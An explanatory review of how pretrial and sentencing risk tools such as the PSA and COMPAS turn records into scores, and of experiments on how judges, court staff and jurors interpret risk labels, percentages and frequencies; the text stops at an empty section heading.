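# How judges and other legal decision-makers read probability scores from prediction tools

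## What a risk score states and where courts use it

A risk assessment instrument turns recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into an estimate of how likely a future event is. In criminal justice, the event is usually a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction. Judges and parole boards receive the result as a score, often with a word like "low" or "high" and sometimes with a suggested action. In a 2019 survey, close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used such a tool before trial, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Most research on these tools comes from the United States.

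### From a police record to a recommendation

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has never served a sentence in jail or prison, and nothing in his record is violent. At his first hearing, a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge usually has a few minutes to decide (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*).

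Suppose the court uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose development the philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded. Court staff complete it from existing records, without an interview. It has nine factors: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each factor earns points toward one or more of three outcomes. Under the scoring rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the man's record comes out like this:

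| Recorded fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

The points leave out much of his case. He gets the same points whether he missed court because a bus failed to come or because he had left the state. The stolen car adds no points, since the current charge counts only if it is violent, and then only toward the violence flag. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the points are also rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring and appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method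 for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event.

Converting points to a score loses a little more information. Totals of seven and eight both become a 5 for new arrest, and anything from nine to thirteen becomes a 6. The developers merged point totals where they saw no discernible difference in outcomes, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the tool in Multnomah County, Oregon. A man of 40 with a pending charge, a misdemeanor conviction, a felony conviction and a past jail sentence also totals seven points, so he gets the same 5 as the 21-year-old. If the younger man had been 23 when he was arrested, his total would have been five and his score a 4.

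According to Lovins and Magnuson, pretrial tools do not provide the actual probability that one person will miss court or have a new arrest. To attach a percentage to a score, someone has to follow people with that score after release and count how many do. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did so for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. Of the people with the lowest score for new crime, 92% had no new arrest or charge before their case ended. Even among those with the highest score, about 60% had none. For court attendance, the figures fell from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest.

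Those percentages do not carry over reliably from one jurisdiction to another. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the rates of missed court appearances were surprisingly similar from one score to the next. The scoring rules are the same everywhere, but a score of 5 may correspond to one rate in New Mexico and another in Wisconsin. A leaflet on Fresno County's website, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment*, shows a "success rate" of 85% beside a new-arrest score of 2, information a judge does not get from a report that gives only the score.

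Some places add a risk label. Kentucky requires risk levels, so its version of the PSA prints words such as "low", "moderate" and "high", according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The label adds no information about the defendant, though people may infer a good deal from it.

The last step is the recommendation. The PSA itself does not make one, as Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) stress in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*. A separate local framework combines the scores with state law, local policy and the county's resources to produce a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. In Multnomah County the framework is a grid, with the six scores for missed court on one side and the six for new arrest on the other. Each cell holds one of five levels of monitoring, from none to weekly phone calls with perhaps one visit a month. Judges there use the scores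 only to decide how closely to monitor someone they are releasing anyway, not to decide between jail and release. In Dane County the framework's recommendation also covered bail, so the same scores of 4 and 5 that could affect only monitoring in Multnomah County could also affect whether a defendant had to post cash.

To limit the loss of information, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one and requires every report to show the answers on all nine factors. A judge who reads those answers can see that the 5 comes largely from a pending charge and the defendant's age.

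### COMPAS, and why decile 8 is not 80%

The other tool that dominates this literature is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. It has dozens of scales, most of which describe a person's needs, such as substance abuse or money problems. Two of its main scales predict general and violent reoffending.

The general scale starts with an equation. In New York's version, the inputs are age at first arrest, age at assessment, the number of arrests per year since the first, and three of the descriptive scales: criminal involvement, problems with education and work, and substance abuse. The equation gives a raw number with no obvious meaning, which ranged from about −2.8 to 1.9 in the data behind Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012).

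The software then compares that number with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people whom agencies had assessed earlier. Northpointe ranked the sample from lowest to highest and divided it into ten groups of roughly equal size, called deciles. In the guide's composite norm group, decile 8 on the general scale covers raw scores above 0.2 and up to 0.4. Someone with a raw score of 0.3 therefore gets an 8, which means that about 70% of the norm group scored lower. Because the decile is a rank, a person can receive a high one even when the outcome the scale predicts is unlikely.

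Deciles also differ in width. Deciles 7, 8 and 9 each span 0.2 on the raw scale, while decile 10 runs from 0.6 to 1.9. The 2012 guide describes eight norm groups, split by sex and by whether people were in prison or on parole, in jail, on probation, or a mixture of these. The agency picks one, and its choice may change the decile a raw score falls in. The draft report *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* shows Wisconsin's corrections department weighing this choice. The guide warns that if the norm group consisted of very violent offenders, a low decile for violence would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

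Finding the probability that corresponds to decile 8 again requires following people who were scored and counting how many are rearrested. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) followed 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 in New York counties outside New York City. Within two years, 42.6% of those in decile 8 had a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanor. The rate was 9.1% in decile 1 and 64.1% in decile 10, and no decile reached 80%.

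Labels remove further detail from the score. COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high on its risk scales. In New York, the arrest rates for decile 7 (36.4%, labeled medium) and decile 8 (42.6%, labeled high) differ by only about six percentage points. The rates for deciles 8 and 10, both labeled high, differ by more than twenty.

### A thousand people on probation

Lansing's figures can also carry the handful of statistical terms that the rest of the subject depends on. Scaled down to 1,000 convicted defendants on probation, with rounding, they look like this:

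| Risk label | People | Had a new arrest within two years | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (deciles 1–4) | 372 | 63 | 309 |
| Medium (deciles 5–7) | 289 | 95 | 194 |
| High (deciles 8–10) | 339 | 182 | 157 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **340** | **660** |

The *base rate* is the share of people in a group who experience the event, here 340 in 1,000, or 34%. Before looking at a score, it is the best estimate of anyone's risk in that group. Base rates vary by place and by event. In New Mexico Courts' *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study* (2023), the rates among released felony defendants were 22.9% for missing court, 19.0% for new crime and 4.7% for new violent crime.

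If a court treats "high" as a prediction of a new arrest and "low" or "medium" as a prediction of none, the 157 people in the high group who had no new arrest are *false positives*. The 158 people in the other two groups who did have one (63 low and 95 medium) are *false negatives*. If the court also treated "medium" as a prediction of arrest, false negatives would fall to 63 and false positives would rise to 351. People often confuse two measures of false positives. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged as high risk, which here is 157 of 660, or 24%. The other measure, which is the relevant one for a judge deciding about a flagged defendant, is the share of flagged people who had no new arrest, which here is 157 of 339, or 46%.

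Counting correct predictions is a poor way to grade such a tool. Predicting a new arrest only for people in the high group is correct for 685 of the 1,000 people. Predicting no new arrests for anyone, without using the tool, is correct for 660. That small difference understates how well the tool separates people by risk, since people in the high group had new arrests at over three times the rate of people in the low group. Researchers therefore mostly report the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

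The table has enough information to calculate the AUC. Pairing each of the 340 people who had a new arrest with each of the 660 who did not gives 224,400 pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher label in 120,901 pairs and the lower label in 37,028, and the labels are the same in 66,471. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.69. Lansing reports 0.71 for the full scale, so reducing the scale to three labels makes the tool slightly worse at distinguishing people who had a new arrest from those who did not.

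*Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 30% chance, about 30 of them should have the event. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If New York had printed "80%" beside decile 8, "90%" beside decile 9 and so on, the ranking of the deciles and their AUC would have stayed the same, but the number beside decile 8 would have been nearly double the true rate.

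New York's scale did well on this test overall, with expected and actual rates close together in every decile, but it was less accurate within some groups. It somewhat underestimated the risk for people aged 16 to 18 and greatly overestimated it for people from their mid-forties on. It also substantially overestimated the risk for some people convicted under the traffic laws, mostly for drunk driving. As a group, people convicted under those laws were rearrested at a rate of 15.9%, compared with 40.9% for people convicted under the penal law.

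### How accurate the tools are

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), the usual reference for pretrial tools, is a systematic review of 11 studies of six instruments, from literature up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise its AUCs as ranging from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool at the bottom of that range puts a pair of people in the wrong order a little over a third of the time, and one at the top does so a little over a quarter of the time. Later results for the PSA are similar or slightly lower. Severson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Bernalillo County with AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court and new crime, and a 2024 follow-up with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 across the three outcomes.

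The violence flag performs worst, at 0.57 in the 2021 study. Rare events are hard for any tool to flag accurately. With a base rate of 4.7%, about 47 people in 1,000 will have a new violent arrest. A flag that caught half of them and wrongly flagged only one in ten of everybody else would pick out about 24 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so four out of five flagged people would be false alarms. Multnomah County's court partners feared the violence flag would misinform judges, so they decided to leave it off the report judges see.

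*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies with 597,665 participants. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Fazel and colleagues describe this performance as "poor to moderate", while Desmarais and colleagues describe a range wholly within theirs as typically "good to excellent", so the AUCs are more useful to a reader than either description.

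Only two of those 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the margin of error included 1, which would mean the predicted number matched the actual number. The published studies therefore provide very little evidence on whether a stated 30% risk really is 30%, though they provide much on whether these tools rank people in roughly the right order. Whether the stated risk is accurate is arguably the more pressing question for someone deciding about a single defendant.

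Researchers can check predictions only for people whom a court released, which complicates all of these figures. If judges jail the riskiest people among those with high scores, the high scorers left to study are the safer ones, and the tool will look weaker than it is. Greiner and colleagues knew of no established method to correct for this. The effect may explain part of the flat pattern in Dane County, though Danser and colleagues thought it more likely that the tool did not sort people well there.

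The other complication is that studies of the PSA and COMPAS mostly count arrests rather than crimes. The PSA's "new criminal arrest" includes citations and summonses, and it counts whether or not a conviction follows. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) notes that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Two people who behave identically can have different outcomes in the data if police patrol one person's street more heavily than the other's.

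### Which decisions, and which kinds of tool

Researchers know most about pretrial release, but courts and parole boards also use risk scores in other decisions. At sentencing, the scores can influence whether a judge chooses prison or a community sentence, or how long the sentence is. Parole boards consult them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Juvenile courts use them when deciding whether to detain a young person or leave them at home. In civil commitment cases, where a court can confine someone it considers dangerous without a new conviction, expert witnesses present scores from tools such as the Static-99.

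The event a score predicts and the period it covers depend on the decision. A pretrial score covers the weeks or months until a case ends, New York's probation score covered two years, and studies of sentencing tools often follow people for about five years. A "high" rating in one setting therefore can't be assumed to mean the same thing in another.

The common label "artificial intelligence" mostly overstates how advanced these tools are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the tools in use around the world largely rely on older statistical methods, which give each of a short list of facts a weight and add up the results. The PSA works this way, and COMPAS seems to work similarly, as far as outsiders can reconstruct it from the little that its maker publishes. The only working example of more advanced machine learning they could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random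 forest, a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees.

Some newer models produce a different kind of probability, one attached to a possible decision. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Jev, a commercial model that takes a description of a situation and a set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. In one test, Jev was given a shoplifting case and a range of sentences from three to nine months, and it spread its probabilities over the sentences. If a model trained on past rulings put 70% on "detain" for the man with the stolen car, the 70% would be an estimate of what a court would do with him. It could be checked when the judge ruled, whereas a PSA score is checked months later against what he does after release. The two numbers can differ widely because courts detain people for reasons other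 than the chance of a new arrest. For example, a court may be almost certain to detain a 60-year-old accused of murder whose chance of a new arrest before trial is very small.

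## How people turn a label or a number into a belief about risk

A judge who reads "high" or "43%" on a report still has to work out what to believe about the defendant. Judges can form different beliefs from the same report, and a judge's belief can depend on how the report words the same fact. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short case description and researchers randomly vary a detail, such as the wording of the risk estimate, to see whether the answers change.

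### One result in five formats

New York's COMPAS decile 8, with a new-arrest rate of 42.6% against a base rate of 34%, could appear in a report in at least five ways:

| Format | Possible wording | What a reader can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "High risk" | Fills in a number of their own |
| Percentage | "A 43% chance of a new arrest" | Doesn't know which people the 43% describes, or over what period |
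| Frequency | "Of 100 people with this score, 43 had a new arrest within two years" | Pictures the 43 and forgets the 57 |
| Relative risk | "1.25 times the average rate" | Doesn't know the average rate |
| Range | "Between 43% and 64%", the span of the deciles that count as high | Picks whichever end fits a view already formed |

A label like "high risk" leaves readers to guess the probability, and toolmakers attach very different numbers to the same word. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal justice risk tools, gives the example of a developer who calls anyone with a probability between 50% and 99% "high risk". The threshold is much lower on FoVOx, a tool that estimates whether forensic psychiatric patients will commit another violent offense. Its "low" band ends at a 5% chance within two years and its "high" band starts at 20%, according to *Assessment of violence risk in 440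 psychiatric patients in China*. The highest estimate in that study was 40%, so even the patients labeled "high" had an estimated chance of violent offending below 50%. In New York, people rated "low" on COMPAS had a new-arrest rate of 17%, which would be "medium" on FoVOx, though the New York figure counts arrests for any felony or misdemeanor.

The information missing from a percentage is less obvious. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against sentences such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify the group. It recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". Similarly, "a 10% chance of rearrest" doesn't specify a time period or whether the 10% describes everyone the police arrest, everyone with this score or this particular man.

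A report that gives only a relative risk leaves out the rate being multiplied. In an example from *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, a treatment that halves the risk of death saves 50 lives in every 1,000 if the original risk was 10%, but only 5 if it was 1%. In court, "twice the average risk" would mean about a 9% chance of a new violent arrest for a defendant in the New Mexico group described earlier, and a 68% chance of any new arrest for a person on probation in New York.

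A single percentage can look more certain than it is, and giving a range corrects this. But a range such as "30% to 50%" is ambiguous. It could mean that people with the same score differ in their risk, or that the researchers aren't sure of the average risk for people with that score.

### Twenty patients out of 100

The question of format arose in mental health law, where clinicians and judges decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital because of what the patient might do. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, showed young adults descriptions of hypothetical patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone. The experiment that most later authors cite is in Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*. They mailed case summaries to all 1,487 members of a US association of forensic psychiatrists,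 and 409 replied.

Some of these experts read that patients like the one in front of them had a 20% chance of committing a violent act after discharge. Others read that 20 out of 100 such patients would commit one. The two statements are equivalent, yet 21% of the first group refused to discharge the patient, compared with 41% of the second. Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the image of twenty violent people that "20 out of 100" brings to mind and "20%" doesn't.

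They also found that clinicians judged the same patients less likely to do harm when the response scale offered finer choices among small probabilities. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgments didn't remove the effect. This is a reason to be careful with any study that asks people for a percentage, because their answers may partly reflect the scale.

If imagery explained the result, a graphic description of the violence should have a similar effect. *Communicating Violence Risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made the psychologists more cautious about the patient, but only if they worked in forensic facilities. Neither experiment involved judges.

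### What court staff take "low" and "high" to mean

Clinicians in those studies saw a number, but McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked 309 people who work in US juvenile courts how they interpreted a label without a number. About 79% were probation officers, and only 15% were judges or magistrates. They came from 26 states, though two-thirds worked in Ohio or Pennsylvania, and they answered online between December 2020 and June 2021.

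Each participant read about Michael, a 15-year-old whom police had arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The description gave his race as Black or White and his risk level as low, moderate, high or very high, the four levels of a common juvenile tool called the YLS/CMI. Participants then estimated, as a percentage, how likely he was to commit another crime in the following year. Later in the survey they estimated the same thing for young people in general at each of the four levels, and did so again for violent crime. These are the average answers:

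| Label | Michael: any new crime | Young people in general: any new crime | Young people in general: violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% | 57% |

Average estimates rose with the risk label, but individual answers varied widely. Estimates for a "low" Michael ran from 0 to 50%, and estimates for a "high" or "very high" one ran from 0 to about 90%, so some readers gave the low-risk boy a higher estimate than others gave the high-risk boy. The averages for "high" and "very high" were only four points apart.

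Nobody can check each estimate, because no published research gives the reoffending rate for each label, but many seem too high. McPhee and colleagues cite rearrest rates of 16% to 40% over two or three years for young people with no earlier court involvement, while participants gave Michael a more than 50% chance of reoffending within one year when he was labeled high-risk. The estimates for violent crime seem even less accurate. Participants expected 57% of very-high-risk youths to commit a violent crime and 73% to commit any crime, which implies that most reoffenders would commit a violent crime, yet violent crimes account for less than a third of youth arrests.

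Readers also didn't distinguish between the events that a label might refer to. Their estimates that Michael would violate probation were 17%, 36%, 49% and 49%, nearly identical to their estimates that he would commit a crime, even though a missed appointment or a day off school can count as a violation. Of the two main groups of readers, probation staff put the chance of violence for a moderate-risk youth at 26%, while judges put it at 19%. In practice, a probation officer often writes "moderate" in the report that a judge then reads.

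In the second half of the experiment, Michael has tested positive for marijuana, which breaches his probation. Judges stated how likely they would be to revoke probation and place him in a residential facility, and probation officers stated how likely they would be to recommend it. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect on the decision into a direct effect and an effect that works through the reader's own estimate of risk.

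The label had no detectable direct effect on the stated chance of placement. Each step up in label (the analysis merged "high" and "very high") raised the reader's risk estimate by about 18.5 percentage points, and each extra ten points on that estimate went with about two more points on the stated chance of placement, or roughly 3.5 points per step in label. The label therefore mattered only as far as it changed the reader's estimate, and two readers with different estimates would treat the same label differently.

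That second route is uncertain because researchers assigned the labels at random but not the estimates. A stern probation officer might both expect more crime and favor placement, without one causing the other. The estimates explained only about 4% of the variation in placement answers. Most participants preferred treatment or a warning for marijuana use, so they put their chance of revoking probation at 10.5% on average, which made any effect harder to detect.

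The 309 participants had also passed an attention check, which a busy court does not have. McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 people for failing at least one question about Michael's age, sex, race or risk level. Close to a quarter of the combined 530 people (123) misreported the risk label or skipped the question a few minutes after reading it. These failures were most common among people who had read "very high".

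### Jurors and the Static-99R

McPhee's experiment had no group that saw a percentage, so we need research on jurors to show whether numbers would have worked better. Most of this research uses the Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99. Experts use the Static-99R in hearings on whether to confine someone as a "sexually violent predator" after a prison sentence ends.

Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarizes an experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Participants read a tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender with a score of either 1 or 6. Some saw the result as a label, some as a risk relative to other sexual offenders, and some as a percentage of offenders who reoffended. They then rated, on a scale of 1 to 6, how likely the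 man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how strictly officials should supervise him.

Participants who saw labels rated the high-scoring man as riskier than the low-scoring man. The difference was small among those who saw relative risk. It almost vanished among those who saw percentages, even though these actual reoffending rates were the most informative of the three formats.

The reason may be what people already believed. Nearly all participants in every group thought the man would probably commit another sexual offense within five years. A low score contradicted that belief, and participants who received one tended to call the results unimportant and hard to understand. Varela and colleagues suggest that people discount low-risk findings because they expect past offenders to offend again. If so, the format affects both how readers understand an unwelcome result and how easily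 they can dismiss it.

Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, ran a similar comparison in a simulated commitment hearing, this time with four risk levels. The participants were mock jurors, volunteers who play the part of a jury. Higher risk led to more decisions to confine, but only when the expert used labels. Participants overestimated the chance of reoffending in general, and especially when the risk was labeled high. Both in their verdicts and in how much risk they thought justified confinement, they treated the four levels as two, low and high.

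Labels thus conveyed differences in risk between people but exaggerated the danger, while numbers had little influence on verdicts. Two experiments with former jurors only partly fit these findings. In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), 103 former jurors read an expert's opinion that a defendant had a 17% chance of violence within seven years and 31% within ten. Those who saw the numbers gave the lowest estimates, but every group overestimated the risk, with average estimates from about 40% to 62%.

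In the other experiment, by Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), 155 former jurors listened to recorded testimony based on a violence risk tool. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes the six versions of the testimony. One gave only the label "medium risk", another gave only a list of the interventions the man needed, and the rest included a percentage, some with further explanation. Former jurors who heard no percentage severely overestimated the risk, while those who heard one mostly gave estimates close to it. Adding a bar chart and a medical example of base rates made no further difference.

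The numbers helped here but not in the experiment by Varela and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams asked for different kinds of answers. A juror who has just heard a percentage for a seven-year period can repeat it when asked about that period, but to choose a point between "not likely" and "very likely", the juror has to decide whether that percentage is high. When Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues asked about a period the expert hadn't mentioned, the numbers no longer helped and former jurors overestimated the risk again. Some may have remembered the figure without drawing any conclusion from it.

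### Format experiments in pretrial and sentencing courts

Judges, magistrates, prosecutors, defense lawyers and court staff see pretrial risk scores, but jurors rarely do. Until recently, nobody had tested score formats on these professionals in a pretrial case. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 of them a vignette about a man charged with stealing from a pawn shop. It presented his risk as a percentage or a frequency, and as a chance of failure (a missed court date or a new arrest) or of success. According to Policy Research's *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don’t Add Up* (2023), the vignettes gave his risk only in numbers and never called it "low" or "high".

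Neither choice of wording changed what participants recommended. Zottola and colleagues found that participants were more likely to recommend conditions on release when the risk was high, but only if the defendant was White. When he was Black, most participants recommended conditions whether his risk was low or high, even when given a clear and correct percentage.

In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys a case in which the defendant's risk was stated as 30%, 40%, 50% or "30% to 50%". Half the versions involved a violent offense. How the risk was presented made no significant difference to release decisions, and the seriousness of the offense didn't change that. Since the single figures ran from 30% to 50%, the result also suggests that a fairly large change in the stated risk had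 little effect on those decisions.

The participants' written reasons help explain why. Many mentioned the defendant's risk, but few referred to the percentage. Participants either interpreted the percentage in their own way or applied other criteria, such as the facts of the case and the defendant's ties to the community. Rodriguez adds in a talk on the same study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, that the analysis may have lacked the power to detect small effects. Defense attorneys were the largest group in the sample, and there were fewer judges than pretrial officers or prosecutors.

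*Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on how seeing a risk score affects people's estimates of risk. The 200 practitioners surveyed in 2013 included 24 judges; the rest were mainly probation officers, prosecutors and public defenders. They read summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that each person would be arrested again within three years. They then saw the person's score on a scale the state was developing, along with the actual rearrest rate for each score, and estimated again.

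| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before seeing it | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 64% | 61% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 35% | 31% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 64% | 50% |

In the four cases where the average estimate changed significantly, it moved toward the tool's rate but stopped well short of it. Even in the last case, where the first guess was most wrong, participants moved only about a third of the way. More than half of the individual estimates didn't change, though the answer scale's ten-point steps would have hidden small shifts.

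Ruback and colleagues doubt that people misunderstood the figures, since the averages moved in the right direction. Practitioners may have trusted their own expertise or seen these cases as exceptions. They may also have thought they had already taken the evidence into account, because the summaries contained the same facts about age, record and offense that went into the score. That last idea is understandable, but knowing those facts is different from knowing how often people who share them are rearrested.

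Format made little difference here too. Some participants saw only the total score, some also saw the factors on which the person earned points, and some saw the whole scale, but their estimates didn't differ. Tables and graphs gave slightly different results in the two burglary cases, in opposite directions, and no differences elsewhere. When participants saw all six versions, they clearly preferred the fullest one, with a graph, so people's preferences are evidently a poor guide to which format will change their minds.

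### Why a belief can change while the decision stays put

In the experiment by Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, former jurors gave quite different risk estimates depending on how the risk was presented, but made much the same sentencing and release decisions. One explanation is that the estimates differed without crossing the point at which a juror would decide differently. Suppose a juror would refuse to release anyone with more than a 20% chance of violence. That juror would refuse release after hearing "31%" and believing it, and also after hearing "medium risk" and guessing 60%.

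Other facts may also determine the decision, whatever the risk estimate. The experimenters suspected that former jurors were unwilling to release the man at any level of risk because his crime was so serious. In Michael's case, by contrast, most court staff would have sent a boy with a positive marijuana test to treatment at almost any level of risk.

The number may also mean too little to the reader to be useful. People who deal with temperatures or prices every day know which ones are high, but a judge who doesn't know the local base rate can't tell whether a 30% risk is unusually high or about average for the people who come before the court. With the label "high", the judge can at least infer that the risk is above average, though that inference isn't always correct.

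Some of the null results may come from weak tests. A choice between two kinds of release contains less information than an estimate from 0 to 100, so researchers need more participants to detect an effect on the choice. Experiments with 155 or 298 participants, split among several groups, can rule out a large effect of format more confidently than a small one.

The format of a risk estimate sometimes changes decisions. The psychiatrists in the 2000 study kept more patients in hospital when they read frequencies, and the mock jurors in the study by Krauss and colleagues changed their verdicts with the risk level when they were given labels. Ruback and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John in which people chose commitment more often after reading that someone was 26% likely to be violent than after reading that he was 74% likely not to be. All three studies concerned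 confining people because they might be dangerous, a decision that depends mostly on the estimate of risk. Format plausibly matters more there than in a bail hearing, where the judge also considers the charge, the defendant's record and the prosecutor's request.

That explanation doesn't fit the results of *Communicating violence risk*, a dissertation, also about civil commitment, with a national sample of 403 US judges. Their rulings were no stricter with labels than with percentages or frequencies. Only 18% of the judges contacted took part, but the sample still included far more judges than any of the other experiments. The result is a reason not to assume that judges would react as clinicians or mock jurors did.

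A risk score can also shift beliefs about guilt, which it shouldn't influence. In Belgium and the Netherlands, judges may see a report on reoffending risk before they decide whether the defendant is guilty. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) tested the effect of this information in an aggravated assault case, with mostly students as participants. Those who learned that the defendant was low risk found his claim of innocence more credible, and people who found it more credible were more likely to acquit. But the share of guilty verdicts didn't differ detectably between the groups.

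### The dispute over labels

The psychologist Nicholas Scurich, the strongest critic of labels, argues in *The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018) that the words have no agreed meaning. The FoVOx thresholds and the spread of answers about Michael both support this. Sorting people into bands also adds no predictive power to the underlying estimate, and in the New York example it slightly lowered the AUC.

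Scurich also argues that the jury should decide where "high" risk begins. That choice depends on how bad it is to confine a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, which is a value judgment that statistics can't settle. If a developer sets the cutoff at 20%, everyone above it is labeled "high" risk in court, which sounds like a finding but reflects the developer's view of an acceptable error. Scurich compares labels to the old practice of experts declaring a person "dangerous" or not, which his field has rejected, and sees no difference in principle when there are three categories instead of two.

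*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a 2026 study by the makers of an updated FoVOx, says that risk bands can be practical but hide differences between patients and make the estimates less precise. Under the original thresholds, a person at 6% and a person at 19% are both "medium", though the second person's risk is about three times as high.

One argument for labels is that judges and practitioners prefer them. Even Scurich acknowledges this, and also that two of the most common forensic tools require labels. In the dissertation on civil commitment, which compared three ways of stating a prediction, judges rated labels the most useful as evidence. Preference proves little, as the Pennsylvania experiment showed, but defenders of labels can also cite the juror studies. They can argue that a percentage, however exact, fails to communicate risk if it leaves a low-risk man and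 a high-risk man looking equally dangerous.

*Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* argues that people also misread risk ratios, percentile ranks and reoffending rates. It agrees with critics that similar tools don't always place the same person in the same category, and that professionals differ widely over what a category means. As a remedy, it explores a common set of five levels for different tools. *Improving Our Risk Communication* applies the same idea to another instrument. If every tool used "high" in the same sense, court staff could at least learn what it meant. Common levels wouldn't answer Scurich's objection about values, however, because a committee would still have to decide where each level begins.

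The preference for labels may be weakening too, at least outside the courts. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* reports interviews from 2026 about a tool for estimating suicide risk after self-harm. Eleven participants (73%) preferred percentages and criticized labels as misleading and outdated. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, also from 2026, clinicians who received both a label and a percentage used them together, and several found the percentage more informative because it showed how much two patients differed in risk.

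Courts could also print the label and the percentage together. In an experiment by Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, former jurors who heard only a label or only a treatment plan overestimated the risk, but those who heard both along with a percentage did not. Presenting all three addresses the overestimates, but the label still contains a value judgment. The clinicians who preferred percentages wanted more guidance on how to interpret them, and acknowledged that it was hard to say at what percentage they should start to worry.

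## Whether a group's rate is evidence about one person

Suppose a report states that a defendant "has a 30% risk" of a new arrest before trial. The figure comes from other people with similar records, but the sentence applies it to him. Statisticians, philosophers and at least one state supreme court have argued over whether a group's rate can be applied to one person in this way. The question is hard partly because the sentence can mean several things.

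### What "he has a 30% risk" could mean

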